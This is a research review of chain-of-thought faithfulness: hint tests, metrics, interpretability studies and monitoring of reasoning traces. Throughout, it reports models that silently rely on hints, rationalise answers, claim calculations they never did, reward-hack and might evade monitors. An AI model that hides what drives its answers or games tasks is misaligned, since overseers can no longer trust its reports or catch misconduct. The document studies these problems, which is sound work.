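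They define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simplified account that keeps the important causes and describes correctly how they relate. It need not report every internal operation. They derive four requirements:

- Causal relevance: each step matters to the conclusion. If replacing a step with its negation leaves the answer the same, the step was irrelevant.
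- Causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the stated reasoning and not on some other, unstated factor.
- Completeness: the chain discloses all the critical causes.
- Soundness: the steps follow the appropriate standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or law.

The running example is a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A model works out that the hypotenuse is 13 cm and the perimeter 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy it and answer 32 without mentioning where the number came from. The steps about the hypotenuse are correct, but they are not why the model answered 32.

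Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions. A model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately, as Camburu and colleagues' snowboarding model may have done. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and say that soundness is not a strict requirement for faithfulness, yet in the next paragraph they call all four conditions "jointly necessary". Their definition of faithfulness requires only the first three. Soundness matters for a different purpose, such as when a doctor or judge wants to act on the reasoning.

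The revised version sorts the known failures by the requirements they violate and by what a reader can still conclude:

| Failure | Requirements violated | What the chain is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalising an answer that a hint or bias produced | Dependence, relevance, completeness | Nothing as an explanation; it actively misleads |
| Silently correcting an error | Relevance, completeness, soundness | The answer is right, though the stated route to it may be wrong |
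| Taking a hidden shortcut | Completeness | Useful if other methods confirm it; it leaves things out but is not false |

A silent correction would occur if a model wrote that a triangle's hypotenuse was 16 and then added 13 to the other two sides without mentioning the change. A reader can spot this in the text. A hidden shortcut doesn't appear there, so finding it requires looking inside the model. In Barez and colleagues' example of a shortcut, a model added 36 and 59 partly by recalling roughly what such numbers add up to, but wrote that it had carried the one. It wrote this after being asked how it got the answer, so the example is better evidence about self-reports than about chains of thought written before an answer.

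Barez and colleagues put hint tests in the table's first row, treating an omitted hint as a failure of dependence and relevance as well as completeness. But, as with Turpin and colleagues' cues, a hint test by itself establishes only that the chain of thought is incomplete, since the answer may still have depended on that chain. The main disagreement, which Zaman and Srivastava later took up, is whether an omitted hint belongs in the first row or nearer the third.

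Barez and colleagues also answer the objection that their standard is too strict because people rationalise too. They give three reasons for holding models to a higher standard than people. First, in critical fields, what people say can be checked against other evidence, such as documents and licences, while users often accept a chain-of-thought without checking it. Second, training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to separate what it thinks from what it says, and people do not normally get such training. Third, researchers may inspect a model's activations, but it would be wrong to inspect people's thoughts at will.

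The second reason is the most persuasive, since Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment produced this kind of separation without anyone intending it. The first is a better argument for checking chains than for requiring them to be faithful, because a doctor's account can agree with the records and still be unfaithful. The third shows that the standard is permissible, but not that anyone can meet it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the more precise tools for inspecting activations scale poorly. Their practical advice is milder than their title, since they want researchers to keep using chains for communication and monitoring, but to test them before presenting them as explanations and to report the results.

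### Whether leaving out a hint makes a chain unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava wrote their reply in December 2025, and it appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. They argue that a chain of thought that fails a hint test may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because it can omit a cause even when everything in it is accurate.

They began by reproducing the usual result with three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of fairly easy questions. At least 80 percent of the chains behind switched answers did not mention the hint. They then ran two other tests on those chains. One was the three-dots test, which a chain passes if replacing it with dots changes the answer. The results varied widely. On one set of questions, with black squares as the hint, 58 of 95 chains by the smallest Llama model passed. On another set, with a metadata hint, only 1 of 471 chains by a 70-billion-parameter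 Llama model passed.

The other test, which Tutek and colleagues developed, alters the model instead of the text. It trains the model to unlearn one step of the chain at a time, then checks whether its answer without any chain has changed. A chain passes if unlearning any single step changes the answer. At least half of the smallest model's eligible chains passed on every set of questions, but long chains had more chances to pass than short ones. A pass also shows only that the model's knowledge of that step affected the answer, which could be true even if the model never used the written step.

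These results do not contradict the hint tests. A chain that passes the three-dots test satisfies something like Barez and colleagues' requirement of dependence, but it still fails completeness if it leaves out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava's results are therefore evidence against placing every omitted hint in the first row of the table, but they do not show that the omissions are harmless. In their revised paper, Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of it is still dangerous.

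Zaman and Srivastava also limit their claim in the final version of the reply. They say that they do not consider all chains faithful and argue "only that the absence of hint words alone does not prove unfaithfulness". This is right, because an account can be incomplete without being false. Their further claim, that much of the measured unfaithfulness is incompleteness, depends largely on a new metric.

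### What faithful@k measures

If a chain omits the hint only because it is a compressed report, Zaman and Srivastava reason, another attempt at the same question might include it. They therefore had each model answer every hinted question 128 times. Let n be the number of answers that switched to the hinted option, and c the number of those whose chains mentioned the hint. Then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

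where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k chains drawn from the n all omit the hint, so faithful@k is the probability that at least one of them mentions it. They average this over questions.

With the professor hint, Gemma, a 4-billion-parameter model, reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata or black squares as the hint, the curves for the small models were mostly flat. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise under the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness. They reject the alternative that a model is only occasionally faithful and the metric is detecting those occasions, because the curve rises steadily and occasional faithfulness should produce similar growth for every kind of hint.

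Neither reason holds up. The curve cannot fall, whatever the data, because drawing more chains never lowers the chance that one of them mentions the hint. If each chain mentions the hint independently with probability p, then for large n

faithful@k ≈ 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each chain independently has a 0.13 chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one does is 0.13 for one chain and 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, for sixteen. A model that omits the hint 87 percent of the time therefore produces the curve that Zaman and Srivastava reported for Gemma. When Gemma answered each question once, it mentioned the professor in 17 to 20 percent of the switched cases. At those rates, the chance for sixteen chains would be even higher, about 0.95 or more.

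The same formula explains the flat curves. With the metadata hint, Gemma mentioned the hint in 10 of 2,282 switched answers on the largest set of questions, or 0.4 percent. At that rate, the chance that at least one of sixteen chains mentions the hint is only about 7 percent. The curves for different hints can therefore look completely different even if the model mentions each hint at random, at different rates.

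The metric rules out the possibility that Gemma always mentions the professor on 13 percent of the questions and never on the rest, because the curve would then stay at 0.13 for every k. The curve rises instead, which shows that mentions are spread over most questions and that the model can mention the hint on questions where a given chain did not. For someone reading a single trace, the single-trace rate still applies. Zaman and Srivastava also describe the extra attempts as a larger budget and blame tight token limits for much of the apparent unfaithfulness, but making sixteen attempts does not lengthen any single chain. Anthropic had found that chains without a mention were longer than those with one.

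The judge, a 20-billion-parameter open model, was also inaccurate. On 100 chains that Zaman and Srivastava labelled by hand, it found only 31 percent of the real mentions, and only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava were mainly worried about missed mentions, and repeated the other two tests using only chains that contained no words from the hint, with similar results. False mentions matter more for faithful@k, because a single reported mention among k chains counts as a success. A judge that wrongly reported a mention in one chain in ten would raise the value at k = 16 to about 0.81 even if no chain mentioned the hint. The flat curves suggest that the judge did not report false mentions that often on the metadata and black-square hints, but they do not show how often it did so on the professor hint.

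### Hints that act through the text

A better argument in the reply comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the chain from the part that bypasses it. Let x be the question, xₕ the question with the hint, c the chain written without the hint and cₕ the chain written with it. If p is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then

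direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

averaged over questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hinted answer has a probability of 0.05 without the hint. Adding the hint while keeping the old chain raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.25. Removing the hint but inserting the chain that it led to raises the probability to 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.55. In that second case the model never sees the hint, so the text alone must have moved the answer.

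Among chains that did not mention the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a positive indirect effect for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black-squares hint. They repeated part of the work on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and on Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, and again often found indirect effects. For Qwen with the metadata hint, the indirect effect was negative, meaning the chains written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed. The pattern in small models may therefore not hold for reasoning models.

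A positive indirect effect shows that such chains influence the answer and are not just added after it is fixed. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* argues similarly that statements in a reasoning model's chain usually serve some function, and that a model may omit a hint that influences its reasoning because mentioning it would bring no benefit. But a chain can influence the answer without being accurate, for example if the model merely copies a conclusion from it. In some of Zaman and Srivastava's own examples, the chain written after the hint contains a false statement or a strained interpretation, such as treating an electrical path as a physical one that must be kept clear. The answer may depend on that interpretation, but a person who sees only the chain will not learn why the model adopted it.

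### Judges that disagree about the same traces

The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as a mention. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which 12 open reasoning models had switched to a hinted answer, and classified each case in three ways. A set of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", detected a mention in 74.4 percent of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to review the cases the patterns missed raised the figure to 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, judged that it had in 69.7 percent.

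The gap was widest for opinions about the answer, where the patterns and panel accepted 97.3 percent and Sonnet accepted 53.9 percent. For leaked grading code, the figures were 80.6 and 77.7 percent. The models' ranking also changed. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the patterns and panel but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Sonnet's overall figure of 69.7 percent pools all cases, most of which involve hints that models tend to mention. It would be about 63 percent if the five hint types counted equally.

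Much of the disagreement concerned traces like the one Young describes, in which a model writes that the professor suggested B and that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The patterns count this as a mention, but Sonnet does not, because the trace presents the hint as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible and says that they measure different things, mention and dependence. Sonnet's reading is better for someone who wants an explanation, because the model gave another answer without the professor's suggestion, so the trace probably misreports what determined its answer. The mention is still enough to prompt a closer look from someone trying to catch a suspicious influence. Young had no human labels, so he could not measure how often any of the three classifiers was right by its own standard.

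The figures for R1 vary widely. Anthropic reported 39 percent, while Young's methods gave 94.8 percent with the patterns and panel and 74.8 percent with Sonnet. The model versions and prompts also differed, so the difference in judges does not explain the whole gap. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also could not reproduce Anthropic's R1 figures. It found that R1 followed wrong hints much less often than Anthropic had reported, but could not explain why. R1 also looked far more faithful with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, although with Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, the result was close to Anthropic's.

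One trace from the replication shows why two judges might disagree. An 87-year-old patient who understands her situation refuses insulin, and the hint, leaked grading code, favours seeking a legal guardian. R1's reasoning refers to the code several times, includes an instruction not to rely on it, and concludes that her refusal should be respected. Its visible response then argues for a guardian without mentioning the code. Opus 4.8 judged that R1 had disclosed the hint and depended on it, while Claude 3 Opus judged that R1 had mentioned the hint but argued against using it. Only a reader of the full reasoning would learn that the code was a factor.

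### Newer models and hints from tools

Anthropic had meanwhile stopped relying on these tests. It reported in the system cards it publishes with its models that recent Claude models seldom used the hints, which left too few cases to examine. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this with results for thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, all of which still followed some wrong hints. The user's opinion had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model often followed the leaked grading code, and it followed the black square on 24 percent of eligible questions.

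All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the method. A right hint can only change an answer that was wrong, and a model that retries the question sometimes finds the right answer without using the hint, which then looks like undisclosed use of it. Anthropic's correction for chance does not remove these cases, because it assumes that random changes of answer are spread evenly across the options. After the replication dropped every question that a model got right in any of five attempts without a hint, the median gap was still 19 points.

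*Lie to Me* cites a more extreme result on 445 logic puzzles, where R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. This is likely because a model can find a valid argument for a right answer without the hint, but a wrong answer is hard to justify without it. If so, an average over both kinds of hint is a poor measure of how often the model acknowledges either kind.

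The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, unlike the earlier GPT-5. But OpenAI shows users only a summary of these models' reasoning, which may leave out a hint even if the full trace includes it. Google and Anthropic also show only summaries for their newest models, so outside researchers can no longer run the 2025 test in its original form on many of the most capable models.

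In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used 15 open models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, to study a more realistic kind of influence. Models that work as agents get information about their users from emails, notes and browsing history. In one scenario, a model advises a liberal or conservative user on a county vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The user's politics appear either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and either as a summary or as raw material from which the model has to infer them.

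Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than mention. A trace passes only if it records a decision to tailor the answer. On every model, traces recorded such decisions less often when the same text came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often for raw material than for summaries. The difference between user and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. They also computed the share of all eligible answers that took the user's side without recording a decision to do so:

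unrecorded adoption = following rate × (1 − recording rate)

This was 3 to 21 points higher for tools. Instructing models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the difference on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the difference narrowed mostly because the traces disclosed less about what the user had said. Telling models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

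These results are harder to interpret than those of a multiple-choice test, because an answer can agree with the user by coincidence. Gema and colleagues partly guard against this by counting an answer only if the model took no side on the same question without the cue. But each question has two sides, and answers took the user's side only 43 to 58 percent of the time. Suppose a user's message changes 30 percent of answers and a tool result changes 5 percent, the traces record every change, and 40 percent of the remaining answers agree with the cue by chance. Answers would then follow the user 58 percent of the time and the tool 43 percent, and 28 and 38 percent of answers would count as unrecorded adoption, even though the traces omitted nothing. The observed difference between tools and users may therefore partly reflect how much each source influences the answer. Repeating each question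 many times with the preference reversed would show how many answers the cue changed.

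## Whether reasoning traces mean what they say

A hint test checks whether a trace leaves out a known cause. It depends on the assumption that the model carries out the steps in the trace as it writes them, so that "3 + 6 = 9" marks the place where the model added 3 and 6. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, reject this assumption. They accept that models solve more problems when they first write a long trace, but argue that nobody has shown that the improvement comes from the ordinary meaning of the text.

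Kambhampati and colleagues prefer the term "intermediate tokens", because calling the tokens "reasoning" or "thinking" assumes what researchers still have to show. In its report on R1, DeepSeek celebrated an "aha" that the model wrote partway through a solution. People say "aha" when something has just changed in their minds, but Kambhampati and colleagues object that when the model writes "aha", the only change is one more token in its context.

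Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. It concerns what a reader can learn from a trace, and they exempt research into how the tokens help the model. They also don't say that traces can never be interpretable. A trace may read like reasoning because the model learned from human writing, whether or not the model carried out the steps. As a speculative alternative, they treat the trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some extra text A such that

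P(the model solves T, given T + A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

and training teaches the model to produce such text. Nothing in this inequality requires A to be readable. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati compares the process to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words barely matter.

### Maze solvers trained on the wrong traces

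The main experiment behind this position comes from the same group's *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025). The group trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Traces in ordinary language are hard to check, so the training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm whose steps a program can replay to flag illegal ones. At each step, A* expands the cell with the lowest g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the line "create 2 3 c1 c2" records that cell (2, 3) is one step from the start and at distance two from the goal.

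Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models on correct traces. For others, they shuffled the traces among the 500,000 training mazes, so each maze kept its correct path but got the search trace from a different maze. The table shows the percentage of test mazes each model solved.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Same kind of maze | Caves made by a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
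| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1 | 95.4 |

A model trained on swapped traces writes an irrelevant search, but the path that follows is usually correct. None of its traces were valid, so they do not show how the model searched the maze, though they may still contribute to its answer. Accuracy fell when training mixed correct and swapped traces, which Valmeekam and colleagues take to suggest that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

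The experiment shows that a model can benefit from writing a trace whose content is irrelevant, but not that models trained on correct traces ignore what they write. Relying on their traces may even make those models do worse, because one bad step in a long search can make the path wrong. Editing a trace and checking whether the path changes would test this.

Valmeekam and colleagues also point out that models trained on correct traces sometimes found a correct path after an invalid trace. On familiar mazes, the model trained without loops produced a valid trace before 97.7 percent of its correct paths, compared with 81.1 percent for the model trained with loops. This is weaker evidence than the swapped traces, because a single error in thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid, and an error on a dead-end branch may not affect the path.

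### Answers computed over rows of dots

The swapped traces may help simply by giving the model more positions at which to compute. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that rows of dots did not help their model, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use them.

In one of their tasks, a model must determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero when the digits in each position are added separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. A model with 34 million parameters learned to solve this task perfectly with dots before the answer, but did poorly without them. In principle, each dot's internal state can hold the sum of one pair. The next layer can then check whether a third item brings each sum to zero, and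 the last position can check whether this worked for any pair.

The model learned to use the dots only when training included written chains that laid out the pairwise sums in a form it could compute in parallel. It did not learn to use them from chains whose later steps depended on earlier results. Dots also have a theoretical limit, because they let a transformer do more work in parallel but do not provide the long sequences of dependent steps that a written chain makes possible.

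Some later models benefit from filler without such training. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45 to 51 percent on fairly easy competition math without a chain-of-thought. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54 to about 72 percent on questions such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, and from 31 to 61 percent on small systems of equations. A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on one task and not at all on addition.

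To check that the model used the dots for the calculation, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the stored internal values at the dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the second run's possible next tokens, and in 13 percent of pairs the model gave that answer. The text of the dots could not have caused this change, because it is the same in both runs.

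They then examined how DeepSeek V3 solved equations with written steps. Each intermediate value appeared in the model's internal state just before the model wrote it. When dots replaced the written steps, the values appeared in the order in which the model computes them when it answers immediately, spread over the extra positions. Large models can therefore also compute intermediate values while processing meaningless text, but on this task the model's written reasoning did not work merely as filler.

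### What carries over from small models

The swapped-trace result is harder to extend to frontier models because the maze models had never learned a language in which the trace meant anything else, and Valmeekam and colleagues supplied the irrelevant traces they were trained on. Similar tests on pretrained models are somewhat closer to the frontier case. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on the maze data and report largely consistent results. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite their group's work on question answering, in which Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on incorrect traces outperformed those fine-tuned on correct ones. But all of these models learned from traces that researchers had deliberately made wrong.

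Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only the answer. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with the models they had trained on correct traces. In the model trained on mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. In the model trained on mazes without loops, accuracy also rose, but that share stayed at about 98 percent. Rewarding only the answer can weaken the connection between trace and solution, but it doesn't always.

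DeepSeek trained an early version of R1, a larger model, only by reinforcement learning, and its traces mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek then trained the model on curated English traces, its accuracy fell, according to Kambhampati and colleagues. This suggests that making traces easier to read can reduce accuracy. But the mixed traces weren't necessarily meaningless, since a person who knows both languages might have followed them.

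Researchers on both sides told Quanta Magazine that negative findings on smaller open models may not hold for the newest ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argued that the company's model reasons like a person, and cited the chain-of-thought released with its 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry. But OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts rewrote with another model's help. Readers can use such a document to check the mathematics, but not to determine how closely the original trace matched the model's computation.

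### The same comparison asked both ways

Another way to test larger models is to ask ordinary questions and look for reasoning that changes to suit the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". The 2026 revision uses 4,834 such pairs, filtered so that giving the same answer to both questions would be a contradiction.

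Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It also answered no when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, writing that the comparison was not meaningful for places on different continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

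Arcuschin and colleagues generated ten answers per question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to similar questions leaned toward yes or no by at least 5 percentage points from an even split.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

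The rate was 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. Raising that budget to 64,000 tokens slightly increased the rate, and the model sometimes invented reasons for an answer where it had previously said it lacked information.

These rates do not measure how many traces are unfaithful. A model that recalled every answer immediately and then composed a justification would pass as long as its answers were right. A flagged pair may also reflect unreliable memory rather than unfaithfulness, because changing the order of the names could lead a model to recall different facts. That fits the 52 percent of flagged pairs in the median model that contained inconsistent facts but no change of argument, but it cannot explain another 18 percent that changed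 the argument while keeping the facts. Arcuschin and colleagues favour rationalization overall, partly because the models' internal states already contained some information about the bias before the reasoning began. Ambiguous questions also inflated their early results, and better filtering lowered the range of rates from 3.2–19.6 percent to 0.04–13.5 percent.

They found another kind of mismatch on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. One problem was to find every n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n ≥ 2. The answer was right, but the text contained no such examination, which is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than the bad argument itself.

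*Would this change your answer?* found further cases on ordinary prompts, using Qwen3-8B with reasoning enabled. Some traces contained no false reason but omitted an important part of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model would do.

### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Paired questions reveal inconsistencies in what models write, but not the computation behind them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced parts of that computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of the model out of features, which are components that tend to respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they mapped how the features influenced each other, then suppressed some features in the original model to check whether its output changed as the map predicted.

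When Claude added 36 and 59, an example Barez and colleagues discuss, one path in the model estimated that the total was near 92, and another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Claude afterwards described carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest it did so because it had learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, but had developed its own way of adding.

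In another case, the chain came before the answer. A user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude's chain gave the cosine as 0.8. The map showed that Claude got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the chain led to the new one.

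Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a problem involving the square root of 0.64 in which Claude's written reasoning matched its internal computation. Features for the square root of 64 were active, as the text suggested, and changing the answer the user proposed did not change Claude's result. When given a difficult cosine and no hint, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one.

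In the hinted case, the written 0.8 was part of the computation, because the next step multiplied it by 5, but the chain's account of where the 0.8 came from was wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues present these as selected successes. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they knew what to look for in the hinted problem. They could not explain why Claude attended to the hint, because the method does not trace how attention patterns form.

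### Which steps affect later ones

Some researchers test single steps to find out how much of a trace has an effect. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had the model regenerate parts of the trace and compared the outcomes, a method called resampling. They also masked one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for every later token changed.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed a related method called AttriCoT. It removes one sentence or other unit from a finished trace and measures how likely the model is to write each later unit without it. The method then fits

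Sₜ = Σ αₛ,ₜ I(xₛ) + Σ βᵣ,ₜ I(yᵣ) + γₜ

where Sₜ is the average log probability of the tokens in unit t, the x's are parts of the question and the y's are earlier parts of the trace. I is 1 if a part is present and 0 if the researchers removed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing "the hypotenuse is 13" lowers Sₜ for "the perimeter is 30" from −0.2 to −1.5. The sentence about the hypotenuse then gets a score of about 1.3 for its influence on the sentence about the perimeter.

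On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, AttriCoT predicted the effects of changes to the trace up to 15 to 30 percent better than the masking method, depending on the model. The study covered four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. AttriCoT may have an advantage on this test, as LIME did on ERASER, because it derives its scores from similar changes. Like the erasure tests, it assumes that influences add up, so if a trace states a result twice, both statements could look unimportant.

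A 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley seems to point the other way. Quanta Magazine reports that 30 to 60 percent of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal causal impact on their answers to math questions, and that removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. Many steps may do nothing, but some may have mattered less because other steps repeated their content.

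The steps in a trace can also depend on one another without explaining the answer. In the swapped maze traces, a line that closes a cell follows from an earlier line that created it, so removing the earlier line would probably make the later one less likely, even though the whole search concerns another maze. To explain an answer, the steps must affect both one another and the answer in the way the text describes.

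### The claims in dispute

Much of this evidence is compatible. Kambhampati and colleagues explicitly exempt *Thought Anchors* from their criticism, so showing that some steps cause others does not refute their argument. The success of swapped traces also does not refute studies that find causal steps in ordinary traces.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the match between the content of a trace and what the model computes may be "spurious rather than causal", and the two bodies of evidence conflict on this point. Xin's experiment with letters in boxes counts against the suggestion as a general account. If the text had only served as a cue for recall, the largest model's result should not have followed so exactly from an altered line.

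It may be safer to take the written results in a reasoning trace at face value than the words around them. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the chains had little effect on performance. The written numbers could sometimes be replaced too, with special tokens that each stood for an entire number. These tokens worked even better than written numbers for multiplying two five-digit numbers, but worse on another task with larger values. A "9" in a chain may therefore store the value 9, but readers can't reliably infer anything from a "wait" or "aha" beside it.

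*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a middle position. It treats the tokens as a record that carries a computation from one step to the next, and advises against reading that record as English. The distinction is useful, but Xin's result shows that the record's role in the computation can match its meaning in English. The experiments with dots also show that a model can compute intermediate results in its internal states at the token positions, without the tokens holding those results.

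The other disagreement is about how far people should rely on traces. Kambhampati and colleagues cite a study by their group in which traces, and summaries of traces, made people more likely to accept wrong answers. They recommend checking the solution itself and advise against relying on traces for safety monitoring until there is better evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues agree that a trace can't certify an answer, but they regard most traces as faithful and useful for spotting unreliable answers.

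## From explaining models to monitoring them

Catching misconduct requires less from a trace than explaining an answer does, because a trace that misstates why a model is about to cheat on a task may still show that it is about to cheat. In 2025, several groups of safety researchers therefore changed the question they asked about traces. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the new question most plainly in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which asked whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, rather than whether they contain everything that mattered to a decision.

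### Why misconduct might show in a trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) accepts that traces are incomplete, but argues that an incomplete trace can still be a valuable extra layer of safety. An automated monitor would read the trace and flag anything suspicious, and the developer could then block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. The paper has 41 authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, and some of them had helped produce the evidence against traces. Ethan Perez and Julian Michael worked on the 2023 tests with reordered answer options, and Joe Benton worked on Anthropic's hint tests.

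Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why monitoring reasoning traces might work. The first is necessity. If the most serious misconduct takes more planning steps than a model can carry out internally, the model must write some of them down. The second is propensity, since models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task, but Korbak and colleagues do not know how much of this is due to necessity and how much to propensity. This matters because further training could remove the propensity, while the necessity lasts as long as the model cannot do the task without writing out steps.

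The paper acknowledges gaps in the argument from necessity. If the argument holds, the text must contain some information the model uses, but people might not be able to decode it. Korbak and colleagues expect that they usually can, because models learn from human writing. A model might also write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust models with important tasks.

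They call the opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could destroy it:

- Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its traces readable, so more of it could make them drift away from ordinary English.
- Developers might train the trace directly, for example to be short or inoffensive, and it might then reflect the model's decisions less well.
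- Training the final answer to please people could also change the trace, because the same weights usually produce both.
- New architectures might let a model reason at length in its internal states without writing anything.

Direct training can happen by mistake. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on how well it could monitor the models. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

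### Text that the model needs

Also in 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished two roles for a chain-of-thought. It can serve as rationalization, justifying an answer the model could have reached without it, or as computation, holding intermediate results the model needs to finish the task. According to *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), they found that chains were more faithful when the task required them.

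METR applied this distinction to the hint test. It first reproduced Anthropic's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard math problems whose answers are whole numbers. It kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. The 131 clues varied in difficulty. One was a note on a code change that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

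To measure how much a model needed written steps, METR asked it to solve each clue immediately and estimated the probability it gave to the right answer. METR classed a clue as trivial if that probability was at least 99 percent, and as requiring a chain of thought if it was at most 1 percent. The three kinds of clue METR took from Anthropic were trivial for every model it tested.

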